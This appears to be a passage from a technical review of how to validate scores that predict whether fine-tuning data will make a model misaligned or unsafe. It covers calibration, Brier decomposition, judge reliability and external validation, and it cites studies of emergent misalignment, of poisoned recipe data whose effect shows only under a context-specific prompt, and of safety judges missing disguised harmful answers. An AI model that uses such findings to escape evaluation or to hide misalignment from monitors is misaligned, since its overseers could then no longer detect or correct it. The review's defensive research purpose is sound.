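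This affects how to read the ECE of 0.05 that Chen and colleagues report for their forecaster. If they had split their 426 test cases into ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with similar predictions would get an ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance. This rough calculation treats the cases as independent. Their forecaster may therefore be better calibrated than 0.05 suggests, but 426 cases are too few to tell. The ECE of 0.11 to 0.12 for directly prompted frontier models is too large to explain by chance.

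The Hosmer–Lemeshow test also sorts cases into groups, usually ten. It computes

H = Σ (Oₖ − Eₖ)² / (Eₖ(1 − pₖ))

where Oₖ and Eₖ are the observed and expected failures in group k, and pₖ is the average predicted risk. A large H gives a small p-value, which is evidence against perfect calibration. For the invented example, H is about 90, far above the usual cut-off of 11.1 for five groups. With the same gaps in 100 jobs instead of 1,000, H would be about 9, and the company would find no significant problem. The probabilities would be equally wrong in both cases.

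Large samples cause the opposite mistake. The test rejected perfect calibration for Chen and colleagues' forecaster on its 2,336 training cases (p < 0.001), but they still consider its calibration good in practice, since the test can detect trivial errors in a sample that large. The p-value also doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low, or by how much. Newer tests are somewhat more sensitive. In simulations with known true risks, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) found that when predictions were off by an average of one percentage point, Hosmer–Lemeshow detected this 35% of the time and a newer test called EDGE 40% of the time. But a more sensitive test still doesn't measure the size of the error, so a calibration curve with an intercept and slope is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a score.

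### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number, and it is possible to separate them. Suppose a share wₖ of the jobs gets the prediction pₖ, and a share qₖ of those jobs fails. A failed job adds (1 − pₖ)² to the score and a harmless one adds pₖ², so the average within the group is

qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

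The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second would remain even if the prediction were exactly right, because nobody knows which jobs in the group will fail. Let ȳ be the overall failure rate. Averaged over the groups, the second term equals

Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)²

Putting the two together, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does in its derivation, gives

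Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term is called reliability, although a smaller value is better. The second is resolution, which is large when the groups have very different failure rates. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate and equals the Brier score of a forecaster that always predicts that rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the decomposition to Murphy in 1973. According to the same paper, a useful forecast should have more resolution than reliability, since otherwise it does no better than always predicting the base rate.

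For the invented example, the calculation is

0.018 − 0.026 + 0.130 = 0.122

The constant forecast of 15.4% scores 0.130. The scaled Brier score expresses the improvement as a share of the constant's score:

gain = 1 − (Brier score / ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Here the gain is only 6%. If the company replaced the five predictions with the observed rates, reliability would fall to zero, the Brier score would fall to 0.104 and the gain would rise to 20%. The order of the jobs and the AUROC would not change, so miscalibration had removed more than two thirds of the score's possible gain.

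*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction, so a classifier that is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution. This could matter for training data, since He and colleagues' activation score ranked one dataset backwards. A company should therefore check that failure rates rise with the score, not just that they differ between groups.

The split above is exact only when many jobs share the same prediction. For risk scores that give almost every job a different probability, Dimitriadis and colleagues recalibrate the predictions and compare Brier scores. Miscalibration is the Brier score of the original predictions minus that of the recalibrated ones, and discrimination is the Brier score of the constant prediction minus that of the recalibrated ones.

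### The forecasting study on this scale

In Chen and colleagues' test set, always predicting the base rate of 22.3% gives a Brier score of 0.173. The table shows how much each forecaster improved on that score, calculated from the published Brier scores.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Gain over the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four signals with logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |
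| Past frequency of each failure, without reading the data | 0.713 | 0.153 | 12% |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |

A forecaster could get about half of the regression's gain just by looking up how often each failure has occurred, without reading the customer's file. Reading the data still helps, but the 23% figure is less impressive than an AUROC of 0.80 might suggest.

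GPT-5.6 Sol has a worse Brier score than the constant prediction, so its reliability term must exceed its resolution by about 0.033. It ranks the cases almost as well as the regression does, so its resolution is probably similar, at least 0.039. Its reliability term would then be about 0.07, a typical error of roughly 27 percentage points. This is only an estimate, but errors that large would make its probabilities too inaccurate to use for weighing the consequences of a decision. Recalibration could probably remove most of this error, because the model already ranks the cases well.

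The constant has a slight advantage in this comparison because it uses the test set's own base rate, which no forecaster could know beforehand. Always predicting the training cases' failure rate of 24.6% (574 of 2,336) would score nearly the same on the test set, at 0.174. If the two base rates had been further apart, a constant taken from the training cases would have done worse, and the forecaster's gain over it would have looked larger.

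Brier scores are also hard to compare between sets of cases, because they depend on how common the event is. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that always predicting the base rate scores 0.25 when half the cases have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score of 0.083 without the four signals may therefore not mean that it forecasts better than the regression, which scored 0.134. The 0.083 comes from a side experiment on how many training examples to show a forecaster, which used only 136 cases from two datasets. One of those datasets consists of harmless questions about health, where failures are presumably rare. If 9% of the 136 cases were failures, a constant forecast of 9% would score 0.082.

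A low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In one of Hoessly's simulations with 1,000 cases, correct probabilities had a median Brier score of 0.054, and adding ten percentage points to every probability raised the median only to 0.064. But if those cases were fine-tuning jobs, a gate with a 10% threshold would block all of them, because the inflated predictions would all be at least 10%.

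### Turning a raw score into a probability

Most scores for training data, including SQSD, are not probabilities at all. To convert such a score, a company needs finished jobs for which it knows both the score before training and whether the trained model failed. It can then fit

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

Machine-learning researchers call this method Platt scaling. Medical statisticians call it logistic recalibration and use it to correct existing probabilities, with logit(p) in place of the raw score. If the fit gives a = −5 and b = 2, jobs with scores of 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 5%, 27% and 73%. The order of the jobs stays the same as long as b is positive.

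In the invented example, logistic recalibration with a = −0.91 and b = 0.87 changes the five predictions to 1.3%, 3.0%, 8.1%, 18.9% and 45.7%, all close to the observed rates. This raises the gain over the constant from 6% to 20%, but a fair test would use new jobs, not the ones used to fit a and b. If only the base rate has changed, adjusting a is enough.

Where the formula assumes an S-shaped relationship between score and risk, isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It lists the finished jobs from lowest score to highest, marks each failure 1 and each harmless job 0, and averages neighbouring values until none is higher than the one after it. Eight jobs with the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 get probabilities of 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ½, ½, 1 and 1. The procedure never reverses the order of two jobs, but it does create ties. Dimitriadis and colleagues also use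 it to draw calibration plots, because it chooses the groups automatically.

In the example with eight jobs, the two highest-scoring jobs both failed, so isotonic regression gives any later job that scores as high a 100% probability of failure. Its flexibility can be valuable with thousands of outcomes, but with few it mostly fits random variation. In Ebrahim's simulations, it did worse than the simpler methods with both 100 and 500 cases.

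Logistic recalibration also needs enough data. Ebrahim tested it on real patients in the International Stroke Trial, where the rate of death or dependency differed greatly between the patients used to build the models and the new patients used to test them. Recalibrating on 500 of the new patients cut the average error from 20–22 percentage points to 1.4–2.3. Recalibrating on 100 cases could make predictions worse. In one simulation with a 10% event rate, it increased one model's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Even with 500 cases, it made predictions slightly worse when the original model was built on 3,000 patients from the same population and needed little correction.

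A large fine-tuning service could realistically collect 500 finished jobs. At the average of $120 that Egler and colleagues paid per fine-tune, the training would cost $60,000, most of which customers would pay anyway. But the number of failures probably matters more than the number of jobs. Ebrahim's harmful recalibration used 100 cases, which included about ten events. If only 1% of a company's jobs fail, 500 jobs would include about five failures.

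The finished jobs must also include high-scoring ones. If the gate is already refusing those jobs, the company can't learn how they would have turned out. The company would do better to collect outcomes before the gate starts blocking jobs, or to train some flagged jobs and keep the resulting models away from customers.

With SQSD, the company would have to combine the example scores into one number per job before fitting the formula. It would probably also need a separate fit for each base model, since the same data can damage some models much more than others.

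### When one threshold is enough

People who think a ranking is sufficient can reply that a gate's probabilities only have to be accurate enough to put each job on the correct side of the threshold. If the gate refuses all jobs with a predicted risk above 10%, it refuses a job whether its predicted risk is 35% or 70%.

The invented example largely supports them. Suppose again that a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which gives a threshold of 10%. The errors of 15 and 25 percentage points in the two riskiest groups do no harm, because the company should refuse those jobs anyway. The smaller error of 7 points in the third group leads to the wrong decision. The score gives these jobs a 15% risk, so the company refuses all 200, including 184 harmless ones. Accepting them all would have been better, because the 16 dangerous models that resulted would have been as bad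 as 144 wrongful refusals.

Medical risk scores can also be useful for decisions when some of their probabilities are wrong. The formula that Riley and colleagues tested made errors at high risks, but it was accurate around 5% to 10%, which may be the relevant range when doctors consider treatment after a heart attack. The errors would therefore probably change few decisions. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an excellent AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. Even so, at every risk threshold from 5% to 40%, using it led to better decisions than giving advanced surgery to all the women or to none.

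A company can skip the probabilities and search its past jobs for the raw-score cut-off that would have cost the least, which in effect calibrates the score at a single point. This works equally well for SQSD or any other score without units, but it needs the same finished jobs with known outcomes as recalibration does.

Estimating even a single point takes a lot of data. In the invented example, 16 failures among the 200 jobs in the third group give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13% for the true failure rate, so the company could not be sure that these jobs belong below the 10% threshold. A group with a failure rate further from 10% would be much easier to classify.

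The argument also weakens when there is more than one threshold, because the probabilities have to be right at each one. A company might accept low-risk jobs, send medium-risk ones to a reviewer and refuse the rest, or use a stricter threshold for customers it knows nothing about. Doctors from different countries suggested thresholds for ADNEX that ranged from 5% to 40%, and companies may well disagree as much.

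A company that wants to predict how many dangerous models its gate will let through also needs correct probabilities for jobs well below the threshold. In the invented example, the gate accepts the two lowest-risk groups. Their predicted risks add up to 14 dangerous models, but only 8 of the accepted jobs produce one.

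## What exactly should the score predict?

All these calculations assume that the company knows which jobs failed. Medical researchers call the method used to determine the true outcome the reference standard. For a formula that predicts cancer, it is usually a pathologist's examination of the tissue. If the pathologist is often wrong, a good formula can look bad or a bad one can look good, and studying more patients won't fix this.

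A company that sells fine-tuning must build its own reference standard. It must decide whether the score should predict the effect of a single example, a dataset or a whole job. It must also decide which failure to look for, which test to use to detect it, and how large a change counts. Two companies that choose differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same score.

### The job as the unit

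A gate accepts or refuses jobs, so the natural unit to score is the whole job, including the base model and settings, because the same dataset can produce different amounts of misalignment under different settings. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code once at the default learning rate and once at 3% of that rate. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment but kept 97.7% of what the model had learned about the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rose as the model learned the harmful data more thoroughly, as measured by falling training loss.

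Chen and colleagues used one training recipe per model, with three passes over the data, so strictly speaking their forecasts apply only to that recipe.

### Why example scores do not add up

Most scores for ranking data rate one example at a time. Adding them up would give a fine-tuning job's risk if each example did a fixed amount of harm regardless of what else was in the file. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by 87 percentage points, and a hundred raised it by 90, even though the summed score would be about ten times as high for the hundred.

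Averaging the scores would solve that problem, but a few dangerous examples would barely change the average for a large file. Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment in models trained on only 5% insecure code when the prompt resembled the training data. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased the misalignment rate under such prompts from 22.3% to 25.0% in GPT-4o, and from 31.2% to 43.3% in GPT-4.1. On some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The team checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

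More openly harmful data does not always cause more misalignment either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares four training sets on Qwen2.5. Insecure code, the least openly harmful, caused almost no broad misalignment. Bad medical advice led to 21.7% misaligned answers, risky financial advice to 13.9%, and advice on extreme sports, the most openly harmful, to only 6.4%. The four sets also differ in subject, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of explicitness, but a sum of ratings for harmful text would have misjudged their risk. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which harmful examples do the most damage also depends on the model.

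Examples also change each other's effects. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into harmful data, most of the damage disappeared. When Chen and colleagues trained four models on a random half of their UltraChat examples, misaligned answers rose more in three of them than after training on all the examples. If effects added up, half the examples would have done about half the harm. This also limits GradShield's leave-one-out definition of harm, which measures an example's effect only when all the others are present.

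Scores for individual examples can still help predict the outcome of a whole job. A company could use data from finished jobs to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the highest score in the file, the share of examples above some cut-off, the model, and the training settings. It would then validate the formula's predictions for jobs rather than the example scores themselves.

### Which failure, and how much of it

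Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models for both broad misalignment and untruthfulness. Training on code caused at least one of these problems in 15 combinations of model and training run, but both in only 5. By their counts, a company testing only for misalignment would have found 7 of the 15, and one testing only for untruthfulness 13.

The choice of questions matters too. The team that discovered emergent misalignment got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. Even the direction of a change can depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after training on school maths, was less harmful on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

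Studies also differ on how large a change must be to count. Chen and colleagues require a rise to be both statistically significant and larger than harmless training would cause. Schreiber and Goldstein require only significance. They grade alignment from 0 to 10 and compare a model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points lower after the insecure code, which counted as a failure. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's larger drop of 1.34 points did not count, because its results were noisier. A company would do better to decide how large a decline it cares about and then ask the model enough questions to measure it.

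The comparison with secure code isolates the effect of the insecure content, which is what the researchers wanted to study. But a company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model needs to compare it with the original model, because any damage from ordinary fine-tuning will affect customers too.

### The same job can fail once and pass the next time

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the seed. After four passes over the data, one version complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%. If the company's limit were 80%, the first would pass and the second would fail. Some of the difference comes from randomness in the answers, since scores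 also varied when the team tested a single model repeatedly. Fine-tuning made the models considerably more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, whether a model showed a detectable failure sometimes depended on the seed. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds planned for each, and had them complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with one seed and six with neither. The last model had results for only one seed, which showed no failure. Larger models tended to be more affected, and the two that became misaligned with both seeds each had more than 200 billion parameters.

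The significance cut-off slightly exaggerates the inconsistency. Llama-3.1-70B counted as a failure with one seed and narrowly missed the cut-off with the other (p = 0.051). But its decline was about twice as large with the first seed (2.06 points versus 0.99).

A job therefore has a probability of failure even when the company knows its data, model and settings exactly, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. If a job fails with probability q, two independent runs of it have different outcomes with probability 2q(1 − q). The two seeds gave different outcomes for 3 of the 11 models with two results, so q(1 − q) averages roughly 3/22, or 0.14. That is also the Brier score of a forecaster who knows every q. Always predicting the overall failure rate (7 of 22 runs) would score 0.22, so knowing every q would improve the score by only a little over a third. Eleven models are too few for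 a precise figure, but a company could estimate its own limit by training a sample of jobs twice.

When misalignment appears during training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every five steps over about 40 steps of training. At the last save before misalignment became detectable, the models had already learned 93% of the task on average. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long and that stopping early usually avoids it.

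This seems too optimistic as a general rule. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented it without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. "Safe" also means only that 720 answers per model showed no significant difference. In validation, a test result therefore applies only to the training job as the company ran it, because a model that tests safe after one pass over the data might fail after three.

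### When the test gives the wrong answer

Suppose that 5% of jobs really fail. The company's test has a sensitivity of 90% and correctly clears 95% of the harmless jobs (its specificity). With invented figures for 2,000 jobs, the results look like this:

| | Test reports a failure | Test reports no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really failed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
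| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

The test reports failures in 9.25% of jobs. A perfectly calibrated score predicts 100 failures, so it looks as if it predicts barely half of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relationship, which here becomes

apparent rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

An imperfect test overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these error rates, the change happens at a true rate of one third. On a calibration plot, the perfect score would therefore look too low for jobs with a true risk below one third and too high for jobs above it. If the company recalibrated the score to these results, a job with a true risk of 6% would get a probability of 10.1%, and a gate with a 10% threshold would reject it.

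Errors in the test also matter to someone who needs only a ranking. If those errors are unrelated to the score, an AUROC of 0.90 measured against the true outcomes would appear as about 0.69, because just over half the apparent failures are harmless jobs.

When the error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

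In the example this gives 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. But the company has to estimate the error rates from cases that people have checked. If people confirm that 100 jobs are harmless and the test clears 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 89% to 98%. The corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 9%, even if the other figures were exact. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the test is weak, because the denominator is close to zero.

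### How reliable safety judges are

Most tests of open-ended answers use a judge, a language model that decides whether each answer is harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers using 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured share of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Much of the disagreement concerned copyright, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. The rate moved by about 4 points for cybercrime and for chemical and biological harms, so judges may be more consistent on the failures that worry companies most. We can't tell from this experiment which wording is right.

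Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the wording. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o labelled a model as having complied in 12.1% of cases, while GPT-5.2 did so in 4.7% of the same cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found six judges fairly reliable on overt violence but poor on advice in regulated fields such as finance. This is a serious weakness here because several emergent misalignment datasets teach bad medical and financial advice. Writing a clearer definition may not fix it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from their own.

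The most negative results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four specialised judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests, many disguised to get past a model's refusals. The judges did little better than chance. However, the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would probably do much better on an ordinary test. More worryingly, the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong on some requests, so adding more judges can't replace human checks.

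Using the same judge to score a model before and after training removes some of the error. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions, its false alarms cancel out and it only understates the rise. But judge accuracy in that study depended on which model had written the answers, and fine-tuning can change a model's style enough to alter the judge's mistakes.

A low reported rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a commercial system that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. With a judge that weak, a reported rate near zero is very weak evidence that the true rate is low.

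### Questions the test does not ask

Multiple-choice tests, such as those Chen and colleagues used, need no judge because a program can read the chosen letter. But the format can change the result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and found differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points in most tests. Models looked 19.6 points less sycophantic in open-ended answers, though part of the gap may come from the different scoring methods. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) points out that a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge can show what a model knows without showing whether it would refuse to share it.

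Even a flawless judge will miss misalignment that the test questions don't elicit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

A validation study that used only the standard questions would record this job as harmless, so it would count a correct flag as a false positive and a miss as a correct prediction. The usual correction for test errors can't fix this, because the people checking the answers would also find nothing wrong.

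Extra questions based on each job's own training data would help, but each job would then get a different test, and some tests would be harder to pass than others. A company could still compare jobs if it also asked every model the standard questions and recorded those results separately.

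## Does a score hold for new models, new datasets and new training settings?

Once a company has decided what counts as a failure and how to test for it, it still has to choose which fine-tuning jobs to check its score on. Jobs left over from building the score are the most convenient, but they use the same datasets and base models, so a score that does well on them may still do badly on a new customer's file or a newly added base model.

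### Internal, temporal and external validation

Medical statisticians classify tests of a prediction formula by how much the test patients differ from those used to build it. Internal validation uses only the original data. Researchers might set some patients aside for testing, or repeatedly build the formula on part of the data and test it on the rest (cross-validation). Temporal validation uses later patients from the same hospitals. External validation tests the finished formula on patients from somewhere else.

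| Type | Patients in medicine | Equivalent in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Held-out patients from the original study | Held-out examples or jobs from the original collection |
| Temporal | Later patients at the same hospitals | Later jobs on the same service |
| External | Patients at other hospitals or in other countries | New customers, base models or training settings |

Riley and colleagues explain that in an external validation, researchers apply the formula as its developers specified it, without refitting. If a company adjusts its score to a new batch of jobs and then measures the fit on those same jobs, the company is testing a new score on the data used to build it.

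A company that keeps offering the same models to similar customers mainly needs to know whether a result is reproducible. If it adds a new base model, it needs to know whether the score is transportable, meaning that it works in settings that differ in ways likely to matter. Riley and colleagues expect performance to change in such settings. They recommend testing a formula in several settings, because good results in many of them make good results in the next one more likely.

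They also recommend questions from PROBAST, a checklist for judging bias in studies of prediction models. One is whether the researchers determined the outcome without knowing the predictors. A fine-tuning company could easily get this wrong by investigating flagged jobs more thoroughly than the others. It would then find more failures among the flagged jobs, and the score would look better than it is. The company should give every job in the study the same test, and whoever grades the answers should not see the score.

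Most tests of data scores so far are closest to internal validation. Researchers rank the examples in Alpaca or Dolly and then train models on groups of those same examples. The SQSD study went beyond this by testing its ranking on models other than the one used to compute the scores, and the order mostly held.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, supplies a formula that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the formula. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the formula raised an alert for 18% of patients, only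 about one in eight of whom had sepsis, and missed 67% of the patients who had it.

According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of this first version at other hospitals gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The formula therefore worked as well as Epic had reported at some hospitals but was useless in at least one, and no hospital could have learned from Epic's figures which result it would get.

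Epic has since released a second version, which seems considerably better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and many alerts were false. The study recommends that each institution validate the model on its own patients.

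A company that bought a data risk score from another developer would be in a similar position to these hospitals. A company that builds its own can also get an inflated figure if it tests the score on familiar cases. While designing their forecaster, Chen and colleagues tested it on three new datasets, but with the 12 models whose outcomes they had used to build it. Their logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.92, and some more flexible methods, such as neural networks, reached up to 0.95. On the final test, with new models and new datasets, the logistic regression got 0.79 and the flexible methods only 0.74 to 0.77, so a team that had chosen its method by the first test would have picked a worse forecaster.

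They avoided this mistake with a more demanding internal test. They left out one of the 12 models at a time, fitted each method on the other 11, and predicted the outcomes for the one left out. Logistic regression did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, almost the same as its later result on the new models. This suggests that a company can learn a good deal from its existing jobs if it splits them by whatever it expects to change. The fall from 0.92 isn't entirely due to new models, though. The three datasets included one written to teach a failure and one with only harmless questions, which are probably easy to tell apart.

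### Scoring data with several models at once

A company that often adds base models would like to score a dataset once and use the result for all of them. In *DataShield* (the July 2026 method, not the compliance score of the same name described earlier), Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with a consensus of several models. They score the data with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and test the result on four other models.

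In each scoring model, they find the three layers where small changes to the weights most affect how often the model refuses. They record the activations there for 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and for the same requests with refusals. He and colleagues had averaged such examples into a single direction. Wu and colleagues instead keep the 16 directions that account for most of the activations in each set, which together form a subspace. An example with activations h then gets the score

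score(h) = ‖P_harm h‖² / ‖h‖² − ‖P_safe h‖² / ‖h‖²

where P_harm and P_safe project h onto the two subspaces. Each fraction is the share of the activation's squared length that lies in that subspace. The score is therefore always between −1 and 1, and it is possible to average the scores from the three models even though their activations are not comparable.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after removing a fifth of the training data at random or by this score. CodeAlpaca contains programming tasks. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

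| Model trained | Dolly, random fifth removed | Dolly, riskiest fifth removed | CodeAlpaca, random fifth removed | CodeAlpaca, riskiest fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 73.1% | 25.2% | 58.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.8% | 16.1% | 37.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 49.8% | 18.6% | 43.9% | 33.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.3% | 11.6% | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| Average | 46.8% | 17.9% | 45.9% | 36.1% |

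On Dolly, the score carried over well to the new models. It did better than rival methods that had scored the data with the model they were going to train. The best of these was SOT, which gives examples more weight the more they resemble safe reference data rather than harmful data. ASRs with SOT were between 20.4% and 28.0%. The consensus score also worked when the team updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. With this full training, removing the riskiest fifth of Dolly gave ASRs of 13.0% to 22.4% on three models, compared with 39.5% to 49.5% for removing a random fifth.

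The score transferred much less well to new data. With a random fifth of the data removed, fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca did about as much damage as fine-tuning on Dolly, but filtering by score prevented only about a fifth of that damage, compared with more than three fifths on Dolly. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues chose to use 16 directions by comparing ASRs on Alpaca and Dolly, which makes those datasets partly development data and CodeAlpaca closer to an external test. Programming tasks may also be harder to judge by their similarity to harmful conversations.

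As with SQSD, filtering data by a ranking that transfers can still leave some models much less safe than others. Removing the riskiest fifth of Dolly left Llama-3-70B with an ASR of 37.8%, more than three times that of Gemma-3-12B.

Wu and colleagues also compared the rankings that single models produce, adding Gemma-2-9B as a fourth scoring model. On average, two models shared about 59% of the examples in their riskiest fifths of Dolly (calculated from the reported overlap), compared with the 20% expected by chance. Yet the correlation between their full rankings was only 0.22. By a rough calculation, agreement about the top fifth alone would produce a correlation of about 0.23, so the models hardly agreed about the order of the rest. On Alpaca the correlation was 0.08. A company that only removes the riskiest fifth might therefore need only one scoring model, but if it wanted to keep only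 the safest half of a dataset, its selection would depend heavily on which model it used.

These are the developers' own results, as Epic's first figures were, and some are more regular than one would expect from fine-tuning experiments. When the team built four rival filters with Mistral instead of Qwen2.5, the ASR rose by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points in all 32 comparisons. Removing the riskiest fifth lowered a measure of general helpfulness by 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight cases. By contrast, Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference between models that differed only in random seed. Wu and colleagues report averages over several seeds, which would reduce the noise, but probably not enough to explain such regular results. A replication by another team would be particularly useful.

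### A relationship that several models share

The straight line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between bad advice in one field and bad advice in another allows a different test of transfer between models. Its formula is

Φ⁻¹(rate in new field) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in training field)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of fields but, if the pattern holds, not on the model.

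For each of 18 pairs of training field and new field, the team fitted the line on four of its five models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the left-out model's own average. For unsafe advice, the median R² was 0.67, and it fell only to 0.65 when they left out both Qwen models together, so the result does not depend on fitting the line to a closely related model.

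The median does not show that some predictions were poor. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than the left-out model's average would have. This is a fairly strict standard, since nobody would know that average in advance. R² was positive in all 40 tests on sycophancy. Whether a result transfers to a new model may therefore depend on the behavior being tested as well as on the model.

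The clearest exception was OLMo-3-7B. After training on bad advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. An invented intercept of −0.5 illustrates the difference. With a slope of 0.5, raising the rate of unsafe sports advice from 50% to 90% would raise the rate of unsafe medical advice from 31% to 56%. With OLMo's slope, it would rise only to 38%. Here the shared line would make the company too cautious, but an exception in the other direction would be dangerous. The company could not have known from the first four models' results that the fifth would be different.

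Changing the learning rate, training length or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the same line, so settings that reduced unsafe advice in the new field did so mainly by reducing it in the training field as well. But choosing which layers to train changed the line's slope. When models learned unsafe medical advice, the slope for home-repair advice was 0.63 if training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if it changed only the last three. A company that validates a score on ordinary fine-tuning should therefore test it again before offering customers a method that trains only part of the model.

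The line cannot screen data before training, but it is evidence that some regularities hold across model families, and an example of how to test for them. The test covered only five models, all with the same training data and the same judge. On 547,156 of the same answers, a judge with different instructions labeled 4.3% unsafe, compared with 25.4% for the original judge. The relationship stayed close to a straight line, but a company that changed its judge could not reuse the old rates.

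### How many runs a validation needs

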